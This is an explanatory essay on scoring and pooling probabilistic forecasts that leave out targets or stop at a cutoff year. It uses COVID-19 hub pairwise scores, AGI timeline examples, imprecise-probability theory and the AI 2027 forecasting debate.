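| | New York | Vermont | Average of what it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 4 | 22 |
| Blue | no forecast | 5 | 5 |
| Baseline | 60 | 6 | 33 |

Blue has the best average only because it skipped New York. In Vermont, the one place that both teams covered, Red did better.

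To compare team i with team j, we keep only the targets that both covered and divide i's mean score by j's. Call this ratio rᵢⱼ. With M forecasters, i's overall score is the geometric mean of its ratios:

θᵢ = (rᵢ₁ × rᵢ₂ × … × rᵢM)^(1/M).

Red's ratios are 1 against itself, 4/5 against Blue and 22/33 against the baseline, so its geometric mean is 0.81. Blue's is 1.01 and the baseline's is 1.22. Dividing by the baseline's mean gives relative scores of 0.67 for Red and 0.83 for Blue. Lower scores are better, so Red is now ahead, and both beat the baseline because their scores are below 1.

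A geometric mean suits ratios because being twice as bad as one rival and half as bad as another averages out to 1. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) found that using an arithmetic mean instead hardly changed the relative scores. The method omits any pair of teams with no targets in common, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains.

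Bracher calls the main assumption "non-informative missingness". Roughly, whether a team skips a target must be unrelated to how well it would have done there compared with its rivals. He checked the overall scores against the direct comparisons and found that they mostly agreed. The hub's combined forecast had 51% of the baseline's error in the direct comparison and 52% in the overall scores. The agreement was weaker for GT-DeepCOVID, which was 1% worse than the baseline in the direct comparison but 12% better in the overall scores. This gap isn't necessarily an error, because the overall score also uses the other teams' results to adjust for targets on which the baseline was hard to beat.

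### What the hub found and what it required

Cramer and colleagues used the method to evaluate 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Each model had made between 9,660 and 15,460 state-level forecasts. The hub's combined forecast had the best relative score, 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline after adjusting for difficulty. The best individual model scored 0.63 and the worst 3.17. Of the 28 models, 18 beat the baseline.

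This comparison included only models with eligible forecasts in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. An eligible forecast covered at least 25 of 51 places (the states and the whole country), all four weekly horizons and all 23 quantiles. The relative scores and rankings changed little when the evaluators varied the coverage thresholds. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* later used the same kind of relative score for 29 models at a similar European hub.

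The rules for entering the combined forecast were different. A team had to supply every quantile and every horizon that the combination would cover, but it could leave out places. The hospital forecasts are the closest parallel to forecasts with a cutoff year. The hub published one combination for 1 to 14 days ahead and another for 1 to 28 days. In an example from the hub's rules, a team whose forecasts stop at day 25 would be included in the 14-day combination but not the 28-day one.

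### Scoring A against a forecaster who continues to 2100

Comparing forecasters only where they overlap also makes sense for AGI timelines, but the overlap is less obvious. A hub team that skipped Vermont gave no probabilities for it, whereas forecaster A (10% by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2050) has given 50% to "later or never". Discarding every outcome after 2050 would therefore scale up her remaining probabilities to total 100%.

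Suppose a new forecaster, C, gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030, 15% by 2040, 30% by 2050 and 70% by 2100. (He is unrelated to the panelist C in the LEAP example.) To compare him with A, we merge everything in his forecast after 2050, as the flood forecasters did with everything after 168 hours. The log penalties are:

| Outcome | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| AGI in 2031–2040 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
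| AGI in 2041–2050 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| After 2050 or never | 0.69 | 0.36 |

We have to merge C's ranges after 2050 before scoring him against A. If AGI arrives in 2070, the 40% chance C gave to 2051–2100 earns a penalty of 0.92, which is worse than A's 0.69 only because he divided the outcomes after 2050 and she didn't. He gave 70% to AGI arriving after 2050 or never, and she gave 50%, so he should score better. His forecast for 2051–2100 still counts when we compare him with someone else whose forecast continues to 2100.

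The rest of the hub's method suits AGI forecasts less well. Each hub team forecast thousands of outcomes, so a lucky week in one state had little effect on its average. AGI forecasts have only one outcome, so the "mean score on shared targets" is a single number that depends heavily on luck. Ratios are also a poor choice. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* notes that they work only if all the scores have the same sign, but a log score based on densities can be positive or negative. The difference between two log scores is easier to interpret, because it shows how far the outcome should shift our trust from one forecaster to the other.

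The gaps also differ. When a team skipped a target, the hub could estimate how hard that target was from the scores of teams that had forecast it. A timeline forecaster leaves out the far end of a single distribution, often because she finds those years hardest to judge. Other people's forecasts for 2051–2100 reflect their own beliefs, which may be very different from A's.

### Pooling A and C

The LessWrong organisers could average their 14 forecasts up to 2100 because all of them had the same cutoff. A and C have different cutoffs. Their equally weighted linear pool is 7.5% by 2030, 22.5% by 2040 and 40% by 2050. For 2100, C's figure is 70%, but A's could be anything from 50% to 100%.

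The simplest response is to stop at 2050, the earliest cutoff, and report a pooled tail mass of 60%. Every published figure then uses both forecasts. But this discards C's forecast for the second half of the century and leaves the pool without a median. It also means that if 20 forecasters continued to 2100 and another stopped at 2030, the whole pool would be reduced to a single probability.

Reporting bounds avoids this. The pooled chance of AGI by 2100 is at least (50 + 70)/2, or 60%, and at most (100 + 70)/2, or 85%. The pool is at 40% in 2050 and at least 60% in 2100, so its median must lie between those years. If C's 40 percentage points for 2051–2100 are spread evenly, C reaches 50% at the end of 2075. A is already at 50% by 2050, so the pooled median can't be later than 2075.

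The gap between the bounds is the sum of each early stopper's weight times their tail mass. For A and C, that is 0.5 × 50, or 25 percentage points. If A were one of ten forecasters and the other nine continued to 2100, it would be five points. The gap doesn't affect the median if the median falls before anyone's cutoff. Adding forecaster B, who gives 80% by 2050, has this effect because it raises the pool to about 53% by that year.

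Borrowing the missing tail from the other forecasters gives a single curve, but the curve depends on how we borrow. When a team's forecast was missing from a weighted combination, Ray and colleagues gave that team a weight of zero and scaled up the other weights to total one. This is reasonable for separate targets, such as deaths in Ohio and deaths in Vermont. On a timeline, it would make the pooled chance of AGI fall from 40% by the end of 2050 to about 31% by the end of 2051, when only C is left. That can't happen, because a cumulative probability never decreases. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub rejected forecasts of cumulative deaths in which any quantile decreased over time.

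A better way is to extend A's forecast with C's conditional probabilities. C puts 70% after 2050, including 40 points on 2051–2100, so he thinks AGI has a 57% chance of arriving in that period if it hasn't arrived by 2050. Applying that 57% to A's remaining 50% gives her another 29 points and brings the pooled probability to 74% by 2100. This assumes that A would agree with C about the rest of the century if 2050 passed without AGI.

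Her own figures give some reason to doubt that. A's hazard for the 2040s is 29%, compared with 18% for C. If C's probability after 2050 is spread evenly, borrowing would cut A's hazard to 11% for the 2050s. If A's hazard instead stayed at 29% per decade, her probability would reach 91% by 2100. The table compares these assumptions with the two extremes.

| Assumption about A's remaining 50% | A by 2100 | Pool by 2100 | Pooled median |
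|---|---|---|---|
| All after 2100 or never | 50% | 60% | end of 2075 |
| Same conditional probabilities as C | 79% | 74% | mid-2065 |
| A's hazard from the 2040s continues | 91% | 80% | late 2059 |
| All in 2051 | 100% | 85% | 2051 |

The two middle rows are both plausible, but their medians are more than five years apart. A's published forecast isn't enough to choose between them, although her reason for stopping might help. Clark, for example, would take a failure by the end of 2028 as a sign that the current approach is deficient, so using more optimistic forecasters' estimates for the later years would contradict his view.

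Bounds are therefore the best default for a published pooled forecast. A borrowed tail is useful when someone needs a single figure for 2100, provided the organisers label the tail as an assumption and show the bounds beside the figure.

### The incentive to leave hard ranges blank

Under the European hub's instructions, *Targets and horizons*, teams had "no obligation" to forecast every target and could choose the ones they were comfortable with. This freedom attracts more forecasters, but it can reward them for avoiding hard questions.

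A forecaster can gain a lot by stopping early if a contest scores each AGI forecast only up to its own cutoff and then compares the raw log scores. By his own probabilities, C expects a penalty of 1.39 if he publishes all his figures, 0.91 if he stops at 2050, and 0.20 if he stops at 2030. His expected penalty falls without any improvement in his forecasting, because a merged outcome has at least as much probability as any of its parts, so merging can lower a log penalty but never raise it. Comparing forecasters on the range they share removes this advantage, since the same outcomes are then merged for C's rivals.

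The pairwise method doesn't stop forecasters from skipping the targets on which they expect to do worse than their rivals. Ray and colleagues describe a model, Karlen-pypm, that was the only one at the hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave in July 2021, and it had the best relative score by a wide margin. A few weeks later it predicted that the growth would continue as the wave faded, and it had the worst relative score. If the team had guessed that its model would do badly near the peak and submitted no forecasts for those weeks, its pairwise score would have reflected only the success.

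Requiring minimum coverage limits this kind of selection. Under the hub's evaluation rules, a team could not submit one-week forecasts and skip the harder four-week ones, but it could still miss up to 32 of the 79 weeks. Stricter rules would have left less room for selection but excluded more teams, and Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that even the existing rules may have excluded valuable approaches. An AGI contest that required an estimate for 2100 would similarly lose people who know a lot about the next five years, or get numbers from them that they don't believe.

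A default tail lets those people take part. The organisers announce in advance how they will fill in any missing years, for example by splitting the remaining probability equally between 2051–2100 and later or never. A's 50% would become 25% and 25%, and she would be scored on those figures unless she supplied her own. Suppose she thinks the split is 40% and 10%. If 2050 passes without AGI, the default gives her a penalty of 1.39 whether or not AGI arrives by 2100. If she had stated her real split, her expected penalty, based on her own beliefs, would be 1.19. She therefore has a reason to supply her own figures if she has an opinion, and can otherwise accept the default.

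The default should be a fixed rule, not the average of the other forecasts. If it were the average, someone who knew less than the others about the late century would score best by leaving it blank and getting credit for their forecasts. Even a fixed default is only for scoring, so the 25% it fills in for A for 2051–2100 shouldn't be pooled with other forecasts as if it were her opinion.

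## The AI 2027 dispute: declining to give precise probabilities

A default tail helps forecasters who have definite probabilities up to the cutoff and no opinion about later years. Some people doubt that anyone should state definite probabilities for AGI, even for the near future.

### DiGiovanni and Lifland

The question came up in 2025 in online comments about *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and soon reaches superintelligence. The accompanying timelines model used several estimated probabilities as inputs. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a 45% chance that the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially, even before AI sped up AI research.

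Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, advised against distributions "more precise than seems justified". If a modeller has no good reason to favour either 40 or 50 as a median, DiGiovanni would keep both numbers and everything between them. But he doesn't consider all numbers equally good. Given a choice between 2030 and 2060 as the median date for AGI, he would reject 2060 because AI is progressing too fast.

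His main reason is that intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produced them. Forecasters learn from seeing how their predictions turn out, and they have had few chances to do that with anything like AGI. Superforecasters' records show that people can predict some kinds of events with some precision, but they don't show how far this skill extends to AGI. Experts also still disagree about it.

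Another commenter objected that this would rule out probabilities for any unprecedented event, and that someone who gives only ranges can't state a median. DiGiovanni replied that a range is still a probabilistic belief, and that it should widen gradually as events become less familiar.

Lifland agreed that nobody can pin down the model's inputs precisely, but he didn't think this made the model less useful. In his view, a new model gives people a framework for thinking about timelines and shows its authors' reasoning more clearly than prose without numbers, so critics such as titotal can criticize particular steps. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he gave a different reason for the scenario itself, saying that a concrete story reaches more people and feels more real than an abstract argument.

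DiGiovanni also valued the explicit model, but he thought that if the authors' beliefs are imprecise, a range would show their reasoning more transparently than a single distribution.

These positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests. AI 2027 could give the range of dates its model produces with 35% and 55% in place of 45%, and titotal could still criticise every step. Lifland's reasons support publishing a model, but they don't justify choosing a single value for each input. But DiGiovanni admits that he has no exact test for when a distribution is too precise. A modeller who can't choose between 40% and 50% may find it just as hard to choose between a range of 35% to 55% and one of 30% to 60%.

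### Broad timelines, and no numbers at all

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many of them have broad distributions themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years ahead.

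He also thinks a single date misleads the public. If a forecaster says "four years", meaning a median, most listeners will hear something like "between three and five years".

A broad distribution can still consist of precise probabilities. Ord spreads his probability over a century, but he gives a single figure of 50% for the chance by 2038 rather than a range such as 35% to 65%. DiGiovanni's objection therefore applies to Ord's median as much as to Lifland's inputs.

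Ord and DiGiovanni also respond differently to disagreement. Ord suggests that simply mixing several experts' distributions is a reasonable option. If one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 and another gives it 80%, an equal mixture gives 65%. Someone who shares DiGiovanni's view could keep both opinions and report a range of 50% to 80%.

Other people decline to give numbers at all. An Effective Altruism Forum user called Guy wrote that Metaculus's AGI forecasts were no more informative than flipping a coin to choose between two periods. He had rough views about when AGI would arrive, but didn't find it helpful to turn them into a distribution.

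Another user then posted the Metaculus community's record on questions about AI. On the 13 questions with forecasts a year before they resolved, the community's average Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This is weak support for Guy because the sample is tiny and because Metaculus's own weighted forecast averaged 0.107 on the same questions, so they weren't impossible to predict.

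### Bounds on the missing years

Many complete distributions fit A's published figures, and we can describe what she has told us by keeping all of them. An event's lower probability is the smallest it has under any of these distributions, and its upper probability is the largest. For AGI by 2100, these are 50% and 100%, the bounds we used for A when we pooled her forecast with C's.

Dempster–Shafer theory gives the same bounds without using many distributions. We assign probability to groups of outcomes without dividing it inside each group. A assigns 10%, 20% and 20% to her three periods up to 2050, and 50% to the later-or-never group, which contains 2051–2100, all later dates and never.

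The belief in an event is the total assigned to groups that lie entirely inside it. Its plausibility is the total assigned to groups that overlap it at all. The first three groups lie inside "AGI by 2100", so belief is 10 + 20 + 20 = 50%. The fourth group also overlaps it, so plausibility is 100%.

The two methods agree because each undivided amount can go anywhere in its group. To make AGI by 2100 as unlikely as possible, we move A's last 50% to dates after 2100 or never, and only the amounts that can't leave the event remain. To make it as likely as possible, we move the 50% into 2051–2100. (The methods can still diverge later, because Dempster–Shafer theory has its own rule for combining evidence.)

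Now suppose A can't settle on a figure for 2050 either and gives 30% to 60%. The bounds become wider:

| Event | F(2050) is 50% | F(2050) is 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 50% | 30% to 60% |
| After 2050 or never | 50% | 40% to 70% |
| AGI in 2051–2100 | 0% to 50% | 0% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 50% to 100% | 30% to 100% |

For AGI by 2100, the lower bound falls from 50% to 30% and the upper bound stays at 100%, so the range widens from 50 to 70 percentage points. In Dempster–Shafer terms, A assigns 30% to AGI by 2050, 40% to "after 2050 or never", and the remaining 30% to the set of all outcomes. This again gives the same bounds.

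This range isn't a distribution over possible answers. If A thought every figure from 30% to 60% was equally likely to be right, she could average them and would have a precise probability of 45%.

A can also narrow the bounds without choosing a full distribution. Suppose she gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and thinks that, in each later decade, the chance of it arriving if it hasn't already is between 10% and 30%. Her chance of AGI by 2100 is then at least 1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or 70%, and at most 1 − 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or 92%. She may be willing to give this range even if any single curve would seem arbitrary to her.

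### How learning can widen a range

To update a range, we apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and take the lowest and highest results. If 2050 passes without AGI, A's range for AGI in 2051–2100 widens from 0–50% to 0–100%. It doubles because all of her probability is now on what happens after 2050, which she never divided into periods.

That happens only if AGI fails to arrive by 2050. Sometimes a probability range widens no matter what we learn, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose A gives AGI by 2050 a probability of exactly 50%, and an adviser is about to tell her whether it will arrive by then. The adviser has the same probability r of being right whichever answer is true. By Bayes' rule, A's new probability is r if the adviser says yes and 1 − r if the adviser says no.

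If A knows only that r is between 40% and 90%, a yes from the adviser changes her probability from 50% to a range of 40% to 90%, and a no changes it to a range of 10% to 60%. She knows before the adviser speaks that her new range will be 50 points wide.

Dilation can make free information look harmful. Suppose a ticket costs $45 and pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2050. Before hearing the adviser, A values it at $50 and would buy it. If she judges a range by its worst case, she will value the ticket at $40 after a yes and $10 after a no, so she will refuse it either way. Judging by her current valuation, she would therefore do better not to hear the adviser's answer. Someone who maximises expected value with precise probabilities never has that reason to avoid free information.

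A defender of ranges could reply that the adviser's answer leaves A in a worse position to judge, because A doesn't know whether to follow the adviser or, if r is below 50%, do the opposite. Someone taking Lifland's approach could choose the midpoint, 65%, and get a definite answer of 65% or 35%. This avoids dilation, but A may have no more reason to choose 65% than 60% or 70%.

### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

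We can still score A's original forecast, because the censored log score and similar rules use only her probabilities up to 2050 and the total after it, all of which are precise. Scoring becomes difficult when F(2050) is itself a range.

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule with real-number scores can be strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version. Its conditions, which can't all hold together, are roughly these:

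- Some rational beliefs are imprecise.
- The score is a single real number.
- The score depends only on the forecast and what happened.
- A small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the score.
- A rational forecast never does worse than some other forecast in every possible outcome.
- A rational forecaster expects a better score from reporting their own belief than from reporting anything else.

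For example, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives. Suppose we extend the Brier score to ranges, and someone reports 40% to 60%. The simplest rule would penalize this range equally in both outcomes, and we have to decide how large the penalty is.

If the penalty is 0.30, the forecaster does better reporting 50%, whatever happens. If it is 0.25, they have no reason to report the range instead of 50%. If it is 0.20, the range gets the better score, but someone who believes exactly 50% should also report the range. The same reasoning applies to any other penalty above or below 0.25, so no penalty rewards both people for being honest.

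The argument also works if the range's penalty depends on whether AGI arrives, though the precise forecast to compare with the range may then be 45% or 70% instead of 50%. Because penalties change continuously with the forecast, the pairs of penalties for precise forecasts form an unbroken curve. Any pair of penalties for the range is therefore on the curve, on the side where some precise forecast has a lower penalty in both outcomes, or on the side where someone with a precise probability has an incentive to report the range instead.

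Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) reach a similar result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They require an honest range to have an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the range. They prove that only a rule that gives all forecasts the same score meets this condition, so no rule can be strictly proper.

We can see why from the case of someone with no idea at all, whose range is 0% to 100%. That range includes both certainty that AGI will arrive and certainty that it won't. For honesty to be the best strategy under either certainty, reporting 0% to 100% must get the best available score whether or not AGI arrives. But then everyone else could get that score by claiming to have no idea, so their honest reports must get the same score, or they would do better by lying.

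Singh and colleagues attribute the result to indecision. Suppose A's range is 30% to 60% and she is choosing between reporting 40% and 50%. If the true chance is 30%, her expected Brier penalty is 0.22 for reporting 40% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. If it is 60%, the penalties are 0.28 and 0.25. Because her range includes both possibilities, she can't determine which report is better.

### Attempts to get round the result

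Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken the last condition. In the example above, that would let us give the range a penalty of 0.25. The forecaster would then have no reason either to lie or to report the range.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* that we can't judge a range of probabilities without knowing what someone will use it for. They assume the user of a forecast takes the action with the smallest expected loss in the worst case, and score the forecast by the loss from that action.

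For example, suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 4. If the forecast for rain is 20% to 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has a worst-case expected loss of 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, so the user takes the umbrella. The forecast then gets a penalty of 1 whether or not it rains. With a precise forecast of 22%, the expected loss would be 0.88, so the user would leave the umbrella at home. The forecast would then get a penalty of 4 if it rained and 0 if it didn't.

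This gives forecasters a reason to help the user, but not always to report their exact range. Forecasts of 5% to 30% and 20% to 30% would lead to the same action and get the same penalty. Fröhlich and Williamson suggest that a range may be needed when the forecaster doesn't know in advance what losses the user faces.

Their method suits repeated events better than AGI. They mainly consider data in which each observation has its own probability, like a series of coins with different biases. The range describes how much the coins' biases vary, and they leave open how to add the forecaster's own ignorance. A's range for AGI reflects only A's ignorance about one event.

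Singh and colleagues add a conversation before the forecast, in which the decision-maker explains how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging its probabilities or using the worst case. The decision-maker then pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision earns. Forecasters can't gain by lying under this scheme, but a different report would often earn them the same payment. If the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, A can report 45% instead of 30% to 60%.

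To prevent this, the decision-maker chooses the method at random after receiving the forecast and tells the forecaster only the probability of each method. Suppose the decision-maker will pick a random point along the reported range and apply the Brier score to it. If the point is a third of the way along, A treats her own belief as the point a third of the way from 30% to 60%, which is 40%, so she wants the same point in her report to be 40% too. Only a report of 30% to 60% matches her belief at every point that could be drawn, so honesty is strictly best.

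However, this works only if A changes how she weighs her own probabilities to match each draw. If she averages the penalties over all draws, her honest range gets a penalty of 0.31 if AGI arrives by 2050 and 0.21 if it doesn't. Reporting 45% would get about 0.30 and 0.20, so the precise report is better in both outcomes, as we would expect from the 2012 theorem. Singh and colleagues accept that the theorem still applies to scoring rules without a random element.

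We could also report the penalties for both ends of a range instead of a single score. If F(2050) is 30% to 60% and AGI arrives by 2050, the log penalty is between 0.51 and 1.20. If it doesn't, the penalty is between 0.36 and 0.92. Forecaster A's original 50% has a penalty of 0.69 in either case, which is inside both ranges, so we can't say which forecast did better. We can rank Forecaster B's 80%, because its penalty is 0.22 if AGI arrives, which is better than the whole range, and 1.61 if it doesn't, which is worse than the whole range.

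Forecasts given as ranges can also be checked for calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen is between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Ten forecasts of 30% to 60% pass if three to six of the events happen. But a forecaster who always says 0% to 100% passes every time, so the test needs a penalty for wide ranges.

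This calibration test doesn't work for a single event. A forecast of 30% to 60% would pass only if the number of events were between 0.3 and 0.6, so it fails whether or not AGI arrives. Fröhlich and Williamson also find, using their own definition of calibration, that the range with the best score is not necessarily calibrated, whereas precise probabilities with the best score are.

### Does acting require a precise tail?

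Having to act doesn't mean we have precise probabilities, although their defenders sometimes argue that we all do, whether we admit it or not. If someone pays for something that is worthwhile only if AGI is at least 20% likely, this shows only that she thinks AGI is at least that likely. Her probability could be a range from 25% to 90%.

Many decisions don't depend on the tail. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on emergency plans that expire at the end of 2040. The plans will save $50 million if AGI arrives by then and nothing otherwise. A gives this a 30% chance, so the expected saving is $15 million and the government should buy the plans. If her probability were a range of 24% to 36%, the expected saving would be $12 million to $18 million. The government should still buy the plans, and Lifland and DiGiovanni would have no reason to disagree about it.

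Ord, for example, thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He doesn't need to know whether the other 80% falls in the 2030s or the next century.

Some decisions do depend on how the tail is divided. Suppose a foundation can set up a trust now for $10 million. If AGI arrives in 2051–2100, the trust will provide help with a present value of $60 million to people who lose their jobs. Otherwise it will do no good. The trust is worth setting up if the chance of AGI arriving in that period is at least one in six, which is a third of A's tail. Her published forecast is consistent with any chance from 0% to 50%, so the expected benefit is between nothing and $30 million.

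Under Lifland's approach, A would write down her best guess and show her reasoning, so critics could see which assumption decided whether the foundation goes ahead. If she splits her tail probability equally between 2051–2100 and later or never, the expected benefit is $15 million and the foundation should go ahead. If she puts only 5% on 2051–2100, the expected benefit is $3 million and it shouldn't.

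DiGiovanni would ask whether A has any reason to think the chance is above or below one in six. If she doesn't, neither option is better on her evidence. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, defends this kind of conclusion for altruists who compare the overall consequences of their strategies, because they can't conceive of many of the relevant futures. The foundation still has to act, but would have to decide on other grounds.

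It could adopt a rule for ranges, but different rules lead to different choices. If it looks only at the worst case, it will keep its money, because the trust might achieve nothing. If it minimises its largest possible regret, it will set up the trust, because it could lose at most $10 million by paying but miss out on as much as $20 million by not paying.

A could settle the matter with a little more information, without giving a full distribution. If she thinks the hazard after 2050 is at least 10% per decade, AGI has at least a 20% chance of arriving in 2051–2100. The expected benefit is then at least $12 million, so both sides should recommend the trust. Asking A whether that chance is above one in six would therefore be more useful than asking her for a full distribution.

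The foundation could also wait if the trust can start later, since by 2050 it will know whether AGI has arrived. Ord warns against relying on this in general, because he expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be left.

The best argument for precision is that using a range can lead someone to make decisions that are bad in combination. Suppose one ticket costs $60 and pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2100, and another costs $30 and pays $100 if it doesn't. A's range for AGI by 2100 is 50% to 100%. If she values each ticket by its worst case in that range, the first is worth $50 and the second is worth nothing, so she refuses both. But together they cost $90 and always pay $100, so she has turned down a guaranteed $10 profit. Someone with a single probability would buy at least one ticket, because the first is a good buy if the chance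 of AGI by 2100 is above 60% and the second is a good buy if it is below 70%.

A can avoid the loss by considering the tickets together and buying both, without deciding how likely AGI is by 2100. This is harder if the offers come years apart and she doesn't know about the second when she refuses the first. A precise tail, even an arbitrary one, would keep her choices consistent in that case, but it wouldn't make her better at predicting when AGI will arrive.
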